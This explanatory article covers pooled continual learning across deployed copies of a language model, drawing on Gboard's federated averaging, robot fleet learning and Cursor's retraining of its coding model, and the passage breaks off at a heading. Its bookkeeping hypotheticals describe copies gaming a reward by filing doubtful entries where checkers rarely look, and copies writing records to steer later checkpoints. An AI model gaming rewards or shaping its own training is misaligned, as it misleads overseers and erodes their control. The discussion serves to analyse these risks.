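# Pooled continual learning from many deployed copies of one language model

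## What it means to pool learning across copies

Pooled continual learning trains a language model on the experience of its many deployed copies, updating the one set of weights that all of them run on. Thousands of copies may be working for different customers at once. If the developer collects records of that work and trains the model on them, a mistake that one copy made on Monday can change how every copy behaves on Tuesday. Phone keyboards, robot fleets and at least one coding assistant already learn this way, within narrow limits. Models that learn whole occupations this way have been forecast but not built. The existing systems can help answer whether thousands of copies that learn through one set of weights would amount to a single learner, and whether that learner could have goals that no single copy had.

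### Copies, weights and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, made of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit's activity affects another's. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 magazine explainer from Transformer, describes how these weights start out random and training adjusts them until the network responds to its input with useful behaviour. The weights hold what the model has learned. A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights, which a developer can test, release to customers, or go back to if a later checkpoint turns out worse.

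A copy is one running instance of the model, with its own conversation or task. All copies of a checkpoint use the same numbers, called the shared weights. Apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words, two copies differ only in the text they are processing. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, notes that one set of weights serves millions of users with different histories and preferences, but nothing in the weights distinguishes those users. Any change to the weights therefore affects every user.

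*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) represents a copy's behaviour as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context, meaning the text the copy has before it (instructions, documents, the conversation so far). For a fixed network design, experience can influence later behaviour only through c or θ.

In ordinary use, a language model's weights θ do not change. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) describe such a model as "trained once and frozen" in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. Suppose a copy learns halfway through a job that a client's financial year ends in June. It can use that fact for the rest of the job because the fact is in its context. When the job ends, the context is lost, and the next copy starts from the same weights without knowing the date. Praise or complaints in a chat do not change the weights either.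 Some products seem to remember their users, but according to Transformer they store notes in a separate database, which the model can consult like an attached file. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* reports that in present agent systems generally, whatever persists is stored outside the weights.

One reason developers freeze the model is that training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it already knew, often suddenly, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Another is that malicious users could teach the model to be racist if every piece of user feedback changed it. Transformer adds that enough updates from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training.

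Fan and colleagues themselves report an early exception to the freeze. They gave an open model with 27 billion parameters (roughly, weights) access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems, blocked the usual training methods, and let it write new values for the weights by its own reasoning. One of its edits made it 6.6 percentage points more accurate on 490 problems it had not seen. But each session started from the original weights, so later edits replaced earlier ones instead of adding to them. The model also learned from practice problems, and the experiment involved no deployed copies.

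A model may not need to change its weights to learn from experience, because it can also reread earlier attempts in its context. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested both methods on a model with nine billion parameters, using 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding reinforcement learning, which changes the weights to strengthen behaviour that scored well, raised it to 51.6%, so most of the gain in these tests came from context. The case for changing weights is stronger when experience accumulates, because old and new experience must share the limited room in a context, and the model has to process the text again each time. Lessons in the weights take up no room in the context, but an update takes a lot of computation, and one that helps with some tasks can hurt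 others. The experiment also stayed inside one environment at a time, so its conditions were very different from those of many copies working in different offices.

The subject here is learning that changes the model's weights, but copies can also share written notes. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), agents with frozen weights built up a memory that other models could use.

### The update cycle

To pool the experience of its copies, a developer has to repeat a series of steps. One round of them is an update cycle:

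1. The developer collects records of what the copies did and what happened next.
2. It turns the records into a training signal. Often this is a reward signal, a number derived from feedback or outcomes that tells training which behaviour to strengthen.
3. It computes new weights from the old weights and the signal.
4. It tests the new checkpoint.
5. If the results are good enough, it releases the checkpoint to all copies, and their work supplies the records for the next round.

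Cursor, which makes a code editor, runs this cycle on its coding model Composer. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, the company collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user interactions, distills reward signals from them, adjusts all the model's weights, runs the new version through its test suites, and deploys it. Each round takes about five hours.

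The robot system in *ESI* (2026) follows a similar loop, although there the language model stays frozen and training changes a second model, which controls the robot's actions. Stripped to the part that concerns weights, its rule is

θ_{r+1} = PostTrain(θ_r, D_{1:r}),

where θ_r stands for the weights in round r and D_{1:r} for the selected training data from every round so far. The new weights change what the robot can do, and hence what it will experience and record in the next round.

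The subscript 1:r marks a difference from Cursor. In *ESI*, the robots' developers keep earlier records in the training data, so a record from the first round can still directly affect the weights in the seventh. Cursor tries to train each checkpoint only on data that the same checkpoint produced, or very nearly so. An old interaction can then affect later versions only through the changes it made to the weights, which later training may gradually undo.

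The test in step 4 is important because an update meant to improve a model's work on invoices could also weaken its refusals of harmful requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that the training behind those refusals is stored in the same weights as the model's skills, with no barrier between them. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, worries that once models learn after deployment, earlier safety tests may no longer be valid. Testing at the end of each round partly addresses this worry, because the deployed copies still run on a checkpoint that somebody has examined. How much it helps depends on how thorough the test can be in the time available.

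### Three ways to pool

Steps 2 and 3 leave open where the learning takes place, and developers have taken different routes.

One way to pool learning across copies is federated averaging, which some phone keyboards use. Each device trains its own copy of the model on its own data. It keeps the raw records and sends only the changed weights to a server, which averages them.

Another way is to collect all users' logs in one place and train a single model on them. Cursor does this. It is simpler to run, and the developer can inspect the data and discard parts of it, but the developer then holds a record of what all its users were doing.

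Training one model centrally on the combined logs gives exactly the same result as training on each device and averaging the weights, provided every device takes a single step from the same starting weights. Each training step moves the weights slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the data, and the direction for the combined logs is the average of the directions for the separate logs, weighted by their size. The results differ when each device takes many steps before the averaging, because each device's weights drift towards fitting its own data, and it computes its later steps from that different position.

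The remaining route uses that drift. The developer lets some copies specialise, perhaps one group on contracts and another on accounts, so their weights differ for a while. It then combines them, either by arithmetic on the weights (merging) or by training one model on the outputs of the others (distillation). The combined model may lose some of what the specialists knew. But unlike with central training on mixed logs, the developer can test each specialist before combining them, and may be able to trace a bad habit in the combined model to one branch.

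### Continual learning, bounded and shared

All of this is continual learning, a term people use loosely. The 2026 sequence of posts "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents" uses a working definition in which a system is a continual learner if it undergoes persistent updates during deployment. An update is persistent if it does not revert when the session ends. Forgetting is a separate failure, in which a later update overwrites an earlier one. An agent can meet this definition just by keeping a file of notes, so the sequence adds that a system learns *effectively* to the extent that it updates constantly, picks up useful knowledge efficiently and keeps its existing abilities.

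*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the sequence, draws two distinctions that matter for pooling. Updates are bounded if something limits how far the system can drift from the checkpoint tested extensively before release, and unbounded otherwise. They are individual if they stay with one instance, and shared if they spread to many. The post treats both distinctions as matters of degree.

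Pooled learning in the weights is at the shared end by definition. The developer decides where it falls on the other scale, and testing every checkpoint does not settle this. One update every five hours would make about 1,750 updates a year. If each test checks only whether the new checkpoint is noticeably worse than the last one, many small changes in the same direction could all pass and still add up to a large change. To bound the drift, a developer would have to keep comparing new checkpoints against the original, or limit how far the weights or the behaviour may move in total. The same post guesses, with stated uncertainty, that companies will keep agents with unbounded updates mostly in-house and release snapshots of them about as often as they can test them thoroughly.

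### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of pooled learning tend to conflate three claims, some stronger than others. A given system may satisfy some of them but not others.

- Lessons persist. The shared weights accumulate what the copies learned and carry it into all later behaviour. A system of which this is true is a persistent learner.
- Unchosen dispositions appear. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, whether or not any aim lies behind it. The claim is that pooling gives the model tendencies that neither its developer nor its users picked.
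- Goals span updates. A goal is an outcome that a system selects its actions to bring about, changing its means when circumstances change. The claim is that the model pursues some outcome over several update cycles, beyond the task of any one copy.

In a hypothetical case, a thousand copies of a model each keep the books for a different small firm. A courier company moves the tax to a different column on its invoices. Forty copies process the new invoice and enter the tax incorrectly, and the people who check the books correct them. Overnight, the developer trains the model on the corrections, tests it and releases the updated version. The next morning, all thousand copies enter the tax correctly, including the 960 that had never seen the new invoice, and they still do a year later. They do this without any mention of the new layout in their context.

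Lessons persist in this case, and the thousand copies form one persistent learner. But suppose the developer compares the old checkpoint with the new one on everything else it can think of and finds the same manners, caution and refusals. Then it has found no change in disposition that it didn't choose. The learner also has no goal that spans updates, since each copy does its own firm's books and stops.

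In a variant of this example, the developer rewards entries that nobody corrects, and a few copies happen to put doubtful items under "sundry expenses", which the checkers seldom open. Those entries score well, so training strengthens the habit, and soon every copy has it. The model has acquired an unchosen disposition, but it need not have a goal beyond the ledger it is working on. If the developer starts to penalise sundry entries, the habit may fade over the next few updates without any copy trying to preserve it.

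To show a cross-update goal, copies would have to act to influence a later checkpoint, for instance by writing records likely to preserve the habit through training, and find another way once the developer had blocked that one. Distinguishing such a goal from a stubborn habit takes more careful criteria. A copy ends with its task, often before the next checkpoint exists, so the goal would have to be stored in the weights, and each new copy would have to take it up from there.

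## Phone keyboards that average their updates

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, uses a small language model on the phone to suggest words as people type. After "I love you", for example, it may offer "and", "too" and "so much". To train that model well, Google needs text like what people type on their phones, and public sources such as Wikipedia don't read much like chat messages. But what people type includes private conversations and passwords, so collecting it on a server is risky, and some users would object. McMahan, Moore and colleagues proposed federated averaging, a way to train on that text while it stays on the phones, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

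### The averaging algorithm

Each round of federated averaging has four steps:

1. The server picks some of the available phones and sends them the current weights.
2. Each phone trains on its own text in small batches, taking one training step per batch.
3. Each phone sends back its new weights and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the weights, counting each phone in proportion to its examples. The average becomes the starting point of the next round.

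In symbols, step 4 is

θ_{t+1} = Σ_k (n_k / n) · θ^k_{t+1},

where θ^k_{t+1} stands for the weights that phone k returns, n_k for the number of examples on that phone, and n for the number on all participating phones together.

Suppose one weight stands at 1.0, and three phones holding 100, 300 and 600 examples return 1.6, 1.2 and 0.9.

| Phone | Share of examples | Returned weight | Change | Effect on the average |
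|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | +0.6 | +0.06 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | +0.2 | +0.06 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.06 |

The new weight is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 1.06. The first phone made by far the largest change, but only a tenth of it reaches the shared weight, and the third phone's small change in the opposite direction cancels that tenth.

Averaging the weights of two working networks can produce a network that works badly. McMahan and colleagues showed this with two networks that recognised handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when the two had started from different random weights, but it made smaller errors on the full set of images than either when they had started from the same random weights. Averaging probably fails after different starts because the networks store similar skills in different connections,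 so it combines unrelated weights. Federated averaging avoids the problem because every phone starts each round from the same weights.

Phones take many training steps per round because their connections are slow and taking more steps reduces the number of rounds needed. McMahan and colleagues measured this reduction on 10 million public social-media posts, treating each of more than 500,000 authors as a separate phone. With one step per round, the model needed 820 rounds to predict 10.5% of next words correctly. It needed only 35 rounds to reach the same accuracy when each simulated phone worked through all its text in small batches.

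### Phones with very different text

One person's typing doesn't represent everyone's. A solicitor and a teenager use different words, and one may type fifty times as much as the other. To test how much this matters, McMahan and colleagues spread the digit images over 100 simulated phones in two ways. One version of federated averaging reached 99% accuracy in 20 rounds when they shuffled the images first, but took 229 rounds when they gave most phones only two of the ten digits. Under some settings, the uneven split made averaging slower than taking a single step per round (1,000 rounds compared with 483).

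Training can slow down because the phones' models drift apart when each trains alone for many steps. The drift is strong when one phone holds only the digits three and eight and another only one and seven. *ForgeVLA* (2026), which applies federated learning to robots, calls such differences between participants the main difficulty of the method. Uneven data does not always slow training, though. McMahan and colleagues also trained a model on Shakespeare's plays, treating each speaking role as a phone, and it learned faster from the natural, uneven split than from shuffled lines (41 rounds against 192). They suspect that the few roles with very many lines made the local training more useful.

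Even when training goes smoothly, one set of weights has to serve every user. The algorithm is designed to reduce the total error over all examples, so people who type more have more influence, and when a small group's habit conflicts with a large group's, the model's predictions follow the large group. If the two groups use a phrase in different contexts, the network can learn both uses. Google also reduces the conflict by training separate models for different languages and regions, such as US English and Indian English.

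The worked example covers only one round, but a rare lesson can build up over later rounds. If 4% of phones use a new slang word and the rest never type anything that contradicts it, those phones push the weights the same way in each round, and their small contributions add up. If a lesson conflicts with the data on most phones, the updates from those phones push the weights the other way in every round.

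### The first test on real phones

Hard, Rao and colleagues (2018) trained Gboard's next-word model this way in *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction*. The model had 1.4 million weights and a vocabulary of 10,000 words. A phone could take part only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, so that training would not drain the battery or use up the owner's data allowance. Each round needed updates from 100 to 500 phones, and each phone trained on about 400 sentences. After 3,000 rounds, which usually took four or five days, the model had trained on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million phones.

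For comparison, Hard and colleagues trained the same network on a server, using 7.5 billion sentences from users who had agreed to share snippets of their typing. On text stored on phones, the federated model's top suggestion was right for 15.8% of words and the server-trained model's for 15.0%. On the server's own snippets, the two were nearly equal (16.4% and 16.5%). In live use, people tapped 2.35% of the federated model's suggestions and 2.36% of the server-trained model's, compared with 2.13% for the older word-sequence model that both were meant to replace.

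So averaging did not visibly reduce accuracy here. The comparison does not isolate the effect of averaging, though, because the two models learned from different text and with different optimisation methods. The text on phones was probably better training material, since the server had only short snippets from Google's own apps, and this may have hidden some loss of accuracy from averaging.

### Limits on what one phone can leave behind

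Keeping the text on the phone protects it only partly, because the phone's updates can reveal what was typed. McMahan and colleagues warned that in a simple word-counting model, the changed weights would reveal exactly which words a person had typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, later demonstrated attacks on Gboard's next-word model that recovered typed words from a phone's update with high accuracy. The attacks could often recover the word order too, and adding noise on the phone did not stop them.

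Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any single one. In the basic version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number. One phone adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it, so each update looks random on its own but the numbers cancel in the sum. The protection depends on the server following the protocol.

This prevents the server from picking out an unusual update and training on it separately, so what each phone learned affects the shared weights only through the average. It also prevents the developer from inspecting a suspicious update and discarding it. Each phone still affects the average as much as before, because the sum is unchanged.

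Differential privacy does put a cap on each phone. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, describe how Gboard applies it. If Δ is the list of changes a phone made to the weights, and ‖Δ‖ is the overall size of that change, the phone sends

Δ′ = Δ · min(1, C / ‖Δ‖).

An update larger than a limit C is scaled down to size C, and smaller updates are left unchanged. The server averages the capped updates equally, so people who type more no longer have more influence, and adds random noise. For Gboard's models, the noise added to the sum has a typical size of 7C in each model weight, which is seven times the largest total change one phone can make across all weights.

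With a cap of 0.2 in the earlier example, the first phone's +0.6 becomes +0.2, and the average of the three changes is +0.1. With only three phones, noise large enough to hide one phone's change would also hide the changes they share. But Gboard's rounds include at least 6,500 phones, so a single phone can move this weight by at most 0.00003, and noise of about 0.0002 hides its contribution. The method still keeps changes that many phones share. If all 6,500 phones returned a change of +0.05, the average would also be +0.05, which is more than 200 times the size of the noise.

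A phone that took part in every round could still have a large cumulative effect. Gboard therefore makes each phone wait between one and six days, depending on the model, before it can take part again. In one training run for US English, no phone contributed to more than seven of the 2,800 rounds.

Together, the cap, the noise and the waiting time support a formal guarantee. For any set S of possible final weights,

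P(θ ∈ S with this phone's data) ≤ e^ε · P(θ ∈ S without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. Small values of ε and δ mean that the final weights give almost no clue as to whether the phone took part. For a German model that ranks candidate words, Xu and colleagues report ε of about 9 with a tiny δ. Since e^9 is about 8,000, that guarantee is loose. It covers the worst case, however, in which the snooper may know everybody else's text, and the effect of an ordinary phone is likely to be much smaller. Google usually reports a related measure, ρ, which is also stronger when smaller. Its values for these models lie between 0.2 and 2.

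The protection did little harm to quality for the larger groups of users. In live tests, people picked the private US English model's suggestions 0.39% less often than those of its unprotected predecessor, while its accuracy was 0.11% higher. The protection required more computation and more phones per round, and secure aggregation notably slowed training. Small populations are harder to protect, because the same phones have to take part more often.

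### Encrypted text on sealed servers

*Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, every Gboard language model in use that had learned from user data had done so through federated learning with differential privacy. These models are still small. For features such as proofreading, Gboard uses large language models, which are too demanding to train on phones. Xu and Zhang describe an indirect way for a large model to learn something from millions of phones. Google has a large model generate chat-like text, trains a small model on phones with the usual protections, and uses the small model to identify which of the generated sentences most resemble real typing. Those sentences then get more weight in training the proofreading model.

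Google has since moved the training from phones to servers. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training text and upload it. Sealed sections of server hardware, whose contents the operator cannot read, then decrypt the text and run the training rounds. Before uploading, each phone checks a public log of the programs allowed to process its data, and the decryption keys expire after a set time. The text used to train these models therefore no longer stays on the phone. Google now defines federated learning by how much control people keep over their data and does not require training on the device. The protection depends on the sealed hardware, which Daly and colleagues acknowledge has known weaknesses.

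The change lets more phones contribute. Under the old system, Google trained a Japanese model for 38 days, but only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. Many never received a task, and others were interrupted. Phones that were available often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be picked, so the model learned more from some owners than from others. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them evenly. With the new system, an English model trained in three weeks instead of two months and met a privacy budget (the ρ above) a third the size, with no measurable effect on typing speed. The largest model that Google had trained this way had 10 million weights, far fewer than a chat assistant has.

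### Larger language models

Researchers have tried to extend federated learning to models with billions of weights, mostly in simulations where the participants, called clients, represent firms or hospitals. Sending billions of numbers every round would be too slow, so most of these methods freeze the original weights and train a small correction, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a large table of weights W, each client learns two thin tables B and A, and the model uses W + BA.

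This creates a new problem, because averaging the two tables separately doesn't generally average the corrections. Suppose each table is a single number, and one client has B = 1 and A = 1 while another has B = 3 and A = 3. Their corrections, B × A, are 1 and 9, which average 5. If the server averages B and A separately, it gets 2 × 2 = 4. Some methods avoid the mismatch by averaging only one of the two tables, which also halves the traffic.

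*Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) tested methods of this kind on two models with about seven billion weights each. Eight clients each had a different language task, so their data were about as uneven as possible. The method the paper proposes had the highest average score and the most even results across tasks, and it exchanged half as much data as averaging both tables would. A competing method, which also shares only part of the correction, exchanged about 4.2 million numbers per client per round on one of the models, equal to less than a thousandth of the model's weight count.

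*FedLoVA* (2026) compares methods at equal total traffic. Its own method reached an average accuracy of 85.1% on a set of language-understanding tasks, against 83.7% and 83.1% for two methods that send twice as much per round and so could run only half as many rounds. The model was RoBERTa-large, which is older and much smaller than present chat models.

Neither result shows how much is lost compared with training on all the data in one place. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) describes that comparison as not fully understood for language models, because many studies cover only one field, one test or one way of fine-tuning. *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching* (2026) compared its federated models with the untuned model instead. With three billion weights, the federated models matched or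 beat the untuned model on three general tests and fell up to half a percentage point short on a fourth. With 1.1 billion weights, they did somewhat worse than before tuning. These tests can reveal damage to general abilities, but they are a poor measure of how well the model learned the clients' own work. The keyboard's near-tie with server training is therefore weak evidence about large models, especially for clients whose tasks conflict.

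Some designs for agents pool text or rules instead of weights. In *FedAgentKE* (2026), each agent summarizes its experience in short written lessons, which a server combines and sends back. *FedWorld* (2026), which shares rules about how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions, points out that similar records may follow different rules at different clients. For instance, two offices might use the same form but require different signatures on it. A written rule could be labeled with the office's name, but an average of weights has no such label, so the network must learn from context when each rule applies.

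### The keyboard and the three claims

What the keyboard learns persists in its shared weights during a training run, but perhaps less so across releases. Within a run, thousands of rounds build on each other, and what millions of people typed shapes suggestions on phones that never took part. The next model doesn't necessarily inherit any of this. Xu and colleagues started their models from public web text, so a replacement had to relearn how people type on phones from phone data. A model is also released only after the full run and a live test on some users, so the intermediate averages never reach the keyboards people type on.

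Google chose to train the model to predict the next word, but nobody chose each association it picked up from users, so it could develop unchosen dispositions on a small scale. Its suggestions could also reinforce themselves, because a word that someone taps becomes part of the text the phone stores for training. Google's live tests track accuracy, taps, corrections and typing speed, which might not reveal such a loop. The privacy cap would not stop it either, because the cap limits each phone's update separately. A tendency too faint to notice on any one phone can survive averaging if all the phones share it.

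The keyboard model shows no sign of a goal that spans updates, and it has little capacity for one. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the uses of Google's system as supervised tasks, in which the right answer comes from what people clicked or typed. Training rewards the keyboard model only for matching the next word, and the model works with a few words of context. It can only suggest words, which affect later weights only if people type them. It cannot send a message, change a file or decide which phones take part in the next round.

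## Robot fleets that train one shared policy

In fleet learning, many robots run the same policy, the function that turns an observation into a physical action. The robots upload their records to a central computer, which trains the policy on all of the records and sends the updated policy back to the robots. Like Cursor, a fleet pools records instead of model weights.

### Google's grasping arms

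*Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) describes an early experiment of this kind at Google. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms at a time made about 800,000 attempts to pick household and office objects out of bins. Software labeled the attempts automatically, counting a grasp as successful if the gripper's fingers had not closed completely, or if the bin looked different after the arm dropped whatever it was holding.

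The arms shared a neural network. Given a camera image and a possible gripper movement, it estimated the probability that making that movement and then closing the fingers would pick something up. To choose a movement, the controller drew 64 candidates at random, kept the six the network rated highest, and drew new candidates close to those. After three rounds, it made the best movement it had found. It repeated this process with a new image two to five times a second.

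At first the arms moved at random and succeeded in 10–30% of attempts. Levine and colleagues updated the network four times during the two months, each time using all the attempts so far. In a final test on unfamiliar objects, the system failed 20 of 100 grasps. A hand-designed system with a depth camera failed 35, and a version that planned the whole grasp from one look failed 43.

The network grasped more reliably when it was trained on more attempts. When the arm had to empty a bin, a network trained on roughly the first eighth of the attempts failed 47.5% of its first 30 grasps, averaged over four trials. The failure rate fell to 36.7% with a quarter of the attempts, 25.0% with half and 17.5% with all of them. The later attempts were also longer and more often successful, so the training sets differed in more than size. Levine and colleagues also credit the variety among the arms. The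 arms' cameras sat at slightly different angles and their grippers had worn unevenly, so the network could not rely on the exact geometry of one arm.

### Training while the robots work

Google's arms received a new network about every two weeks, on average. *SOP* (2026), from the robot maker AgiBot, describes a fleet that receives new weights throughout a session of a few hours. Its ten two-armed robots share a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and produces arm movements. Four of the robots restocked shelves, three folded laundry and three assembled boxes. When a robot was about to fail, a person could take control, and the correction went into the training data.

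The central computer trained the policy on a mixture of these new records and older demonstrations, and published new weights every 25 training steps. The robots usually fetched the new weights within seconds or tens of seconds, but switched to them only between attempts. Each of the three kinds of task got an equal share of the training, regardless of how many records it produced. Training left the language part of the model frozen and changed only the parts that process images and produce movements. After three hours, the shared policy succeeded in 94–98% of trials on the three kinds of task.

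*SOP* compared fleets of one, two and four robots on shelf restocking to measure the effect of adding robots. The last column shows the number of robots multiplied by the time they took.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% success | Robot-minutes used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

*SOP* calls this speedup approximately linear, which overstates it. Four robots reached the same level 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65% more total robot time. Their higher success after three hours could come from having four times as much data or more varied data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

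*SOP* suggests that a policy trained on one robot overfits to the quirks of that robot's workstation. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) provides some support for this. It trained policies for five tabletop tasks and tested them on two robots that had supplied no training data. On the three harder tasks, training with human corrections from a single robot could make the policy worse, which the paper attributes to overfitting to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

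Training a policy on records of its own work also seems to help more than adding demonstrations. In *SOP*, a model trained on half of the available demonstrations succeeded in about 57% of trials. Another 80 hours of human demonstrations raised this only to 61%, but three hours of fleet training raised it to 80%. Demonstrations show a task going well, so they may not include the mistakes this policy makes.

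### Using the failures

Human corrections are hard to scale because somebody has to watch the robots. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) also used corrections but relied mainly on reinforcement learning. Sixteen AgiBot robots shared one policy for eight tasks, including brewing tea and mixing cocktails, and received new weights every 50 training steps. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 otherwise.

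With a reward this sparse, training has to work out which of several minutes of movements deserve the credit. A second network therefore estimates the value of each short run of movements, and training pushes its estimate towards

y = r + γ^H · Quant_τ(V(s′)).

Here r is any reward received during the run, H is the number of movements in the run, s′ is the situation the run leads to, and γ is a discount of at most 1. V(s′) is a range of estimated values for what the robots have done from s′. Quant_τ picks one value from this range, a higher one when the estimates agree and a lower one when they are spread out. If serving the tea earns the reward, pouring it well gains value because it leads to serving, and so does the good grasp before it. A clumsy grasp that tends to end in a spill loses value.

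On the tasks that took several minutes, the average score rose from 0.79 to 0.91 after the robots had learned together for four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. The score counts completed steps, with half credit for a step that needed a second try. *Learning while Deploying* (2026), AGIBOT's own account, emphasizes that the policy learned from failed attempts, retries and recoveries, whereas earlier systems had often kept only the best runs for the next policy to imitate.

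*Learning from Fleet Experience* returns to imitating successful runs, but uses failures to decide which parts of them to practise. An operator marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The system takes up to three seconds from just before a failed attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful runs for moments with similar camera views and joint states. It typically picks the ten closest matches and raises their weight in the training data, so that the policy practises them more often. Each later search multiplies the old weights by 0.88 before adding to them, so 28% of the boost remains after ten more searches.

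Pooled records can contain both a problem and its solution when no single robot's records do. For example, one robot might keep dropping a charger while another places it correctly from almost the same position. On a phone-packing task, training with 96 robots raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%, with no further human demonstrations or corrections. With 16 robots, the rate reached 86.7%.

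Staff still labelled every attempt, reset the scene and watched for danger, and the 96 robots stopped when the staff had lunch. "Deployment" in this experiment meant working at a staffed training site, which is very different from working unsupervised in someone's home.

### What one shared policy gains and risks

A larger fleet encounters rare events sooner. During the 96-robot run, a fault such as a lost network connection or a low battery interrupted some robot every 22 minutes on average. That is about one fault per 35 robot-hours, so a single robot working eight hours a day would typically have gone more than four days between faults. The policy did not learn from these interruptions, but the same arithmetic applies to a rare mistake in a task. If an event happens once in T hours of work, N robots doing similar work will encounter it about every T/N hours.

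Once training has corrected a failure, every robot can receive the correction. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports that success at plugging in a charger and handling a phone rose from 60.0% to 97.5% on the two robots that had contributed no data. Those robots were the same model as the others, so the result shows that lessons transfer between individual machines, which differ slightly in calibration and wear. It doesn't show that lessons transfer between designs. Levine and colleagues expected their own network to perform poorly on very different robots, or with objects on shelves instead of flat surfaces.

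Bad updates also spread through the shared policy. With data from only eight robots, the same training method made the policy worse at two of the five tasks, phone packing and stool assembly. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that eight robots had not produced enough varied successes to match the failures. In another test, with 16 robots, the researchers switched off the search for relevant moments and let the policy imitate all successful runs equally. Success at phone packing fell from 79.2% before training to 64.2%, and the drop appeared on robots whose own experience had not contributed to it.

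Tests after training revealed these losses. However, the published procedures of *SOP* and Wang and colleagues send newly computed weights straight to the fleet, without the test that comes before release in the update cycle. This may be reasonable when people are standing next to the robots, but with thousands of unattended machines, a fault could reach all of them before anyone had measured it.

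Updating more often does not always improve results. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, robots succeeded in 86.7% of trials when they received new weights every 500 training steps, compared with 75.0% at every 100 steps and 80.0% at every 1,500. Each figure comes from 120 trials, so the difference between 500 and 1,500 steps could be chance. The robots may have done worse at 100 steps because they gathered too little experience with each version.

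### Separate learners that exchange knowledge

A fleet could also share lessons without sharing one set of weights. *A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a collective with no central authority, in which each machine learns on its own hardware throughout its working life. A machine can request knowledge from others, which might come as data, weights or some other representation, and add it to its own model. If one machine has already mastered a task, another can start from its policy and improve it.

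In both the collective and the central fleet, machines can learn from a dangerous experience that only another machine went through. But Soltoggio and colleagues argue that the failure of one small learner does less damage than the failure of a central model that controls large systems. If the collective loses some machines, the rest still hold most of the knowledge, and because the machines differ, they are less likely to share the same weakness.

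This protection is weaker if machines copy each other readily, because a mistaken lesson can then spread from one to the next. The proposal assumes that the machines do not share knowledge in order to deceive or harm each other. It leaves open how a machine would find the relevant parts of what thousands of others have learned, and how it would add them without forgetting its own skills. Fixes would also spread less reliably, because a machine that can decline bad lessons might decline useful corrections. A developer checking the collective would have to test thousands of different models, whereas a central fleet has one policy and perhaps a few recent versions of it.

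The choice also affects how many learners there are. In the collective, each machine is a persistent learner with its own weights and history, while the central fleet has one learner, the shared policy. Removing a robot from the central fleet doesn't erase anything the policy learned from it.

### Persistence, habits and goals in a fleet

In the fleet experiments, the shared weights accumulate what the robots learn, but mostly over hours. Google's robot arms come closest to long-term accumulation, with two months of data and every attempt available for retraining. *Learning from Fleet Experience* keeps only a rolling window of successful runs, so what the policy learned from older runs remains only in the weights. *SOP* leaves open how a fleet could keep learning new skills without forgetting earlier ones.

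Google's network also learned a habit that nobody had specified. It grasped hard objects from both sides, but with sponges and paper tissues it pushed one finger into the middle and pinched. This habit was useful, but Levine and colleagues had rewarded only the outcome, so training would have strengthened any method that passed the success check, including one that damaged the sponge.

There is no sign of a goal that spans updates, and the training does not directly encourage one. People choose the task and decide what counts as success. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the term for future value disappears when an attempt ends, so a movement gets no credit for what happens in later attempts. The robots fetch new weights only between attempts, so no attempt spans two checkpoints, and rewards received under a later checkpoint cannot reinforce actions taken under an earlier one. This separation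 depends on how the developers divided the work into attempts. If they treated a household robot's whole month as one attempt and updated its weights every night, rewards received under later checkpoints could reinforce actions taken before them.

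## Cursor's coding model, retrained on its users

Cursor's model Composer reads files, runs commands and edits code at a programmer's request. Programmers don't mark each attempt as a success or a failure, as staff did in the largest of the robot experiments, so Cursor infers a grade from what they do next. If a programmer keeps an edit, it was probably useful, and if they reply with a complaint, it probably wasn't. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described how Cursor turns these reactions into training for every copy of the model.

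Developers mostly train coding models in simulated projects, where software can check the result. The computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder. Training on real sessions avoids the errors that come from simulating the user.

### From a keystroke to a reward

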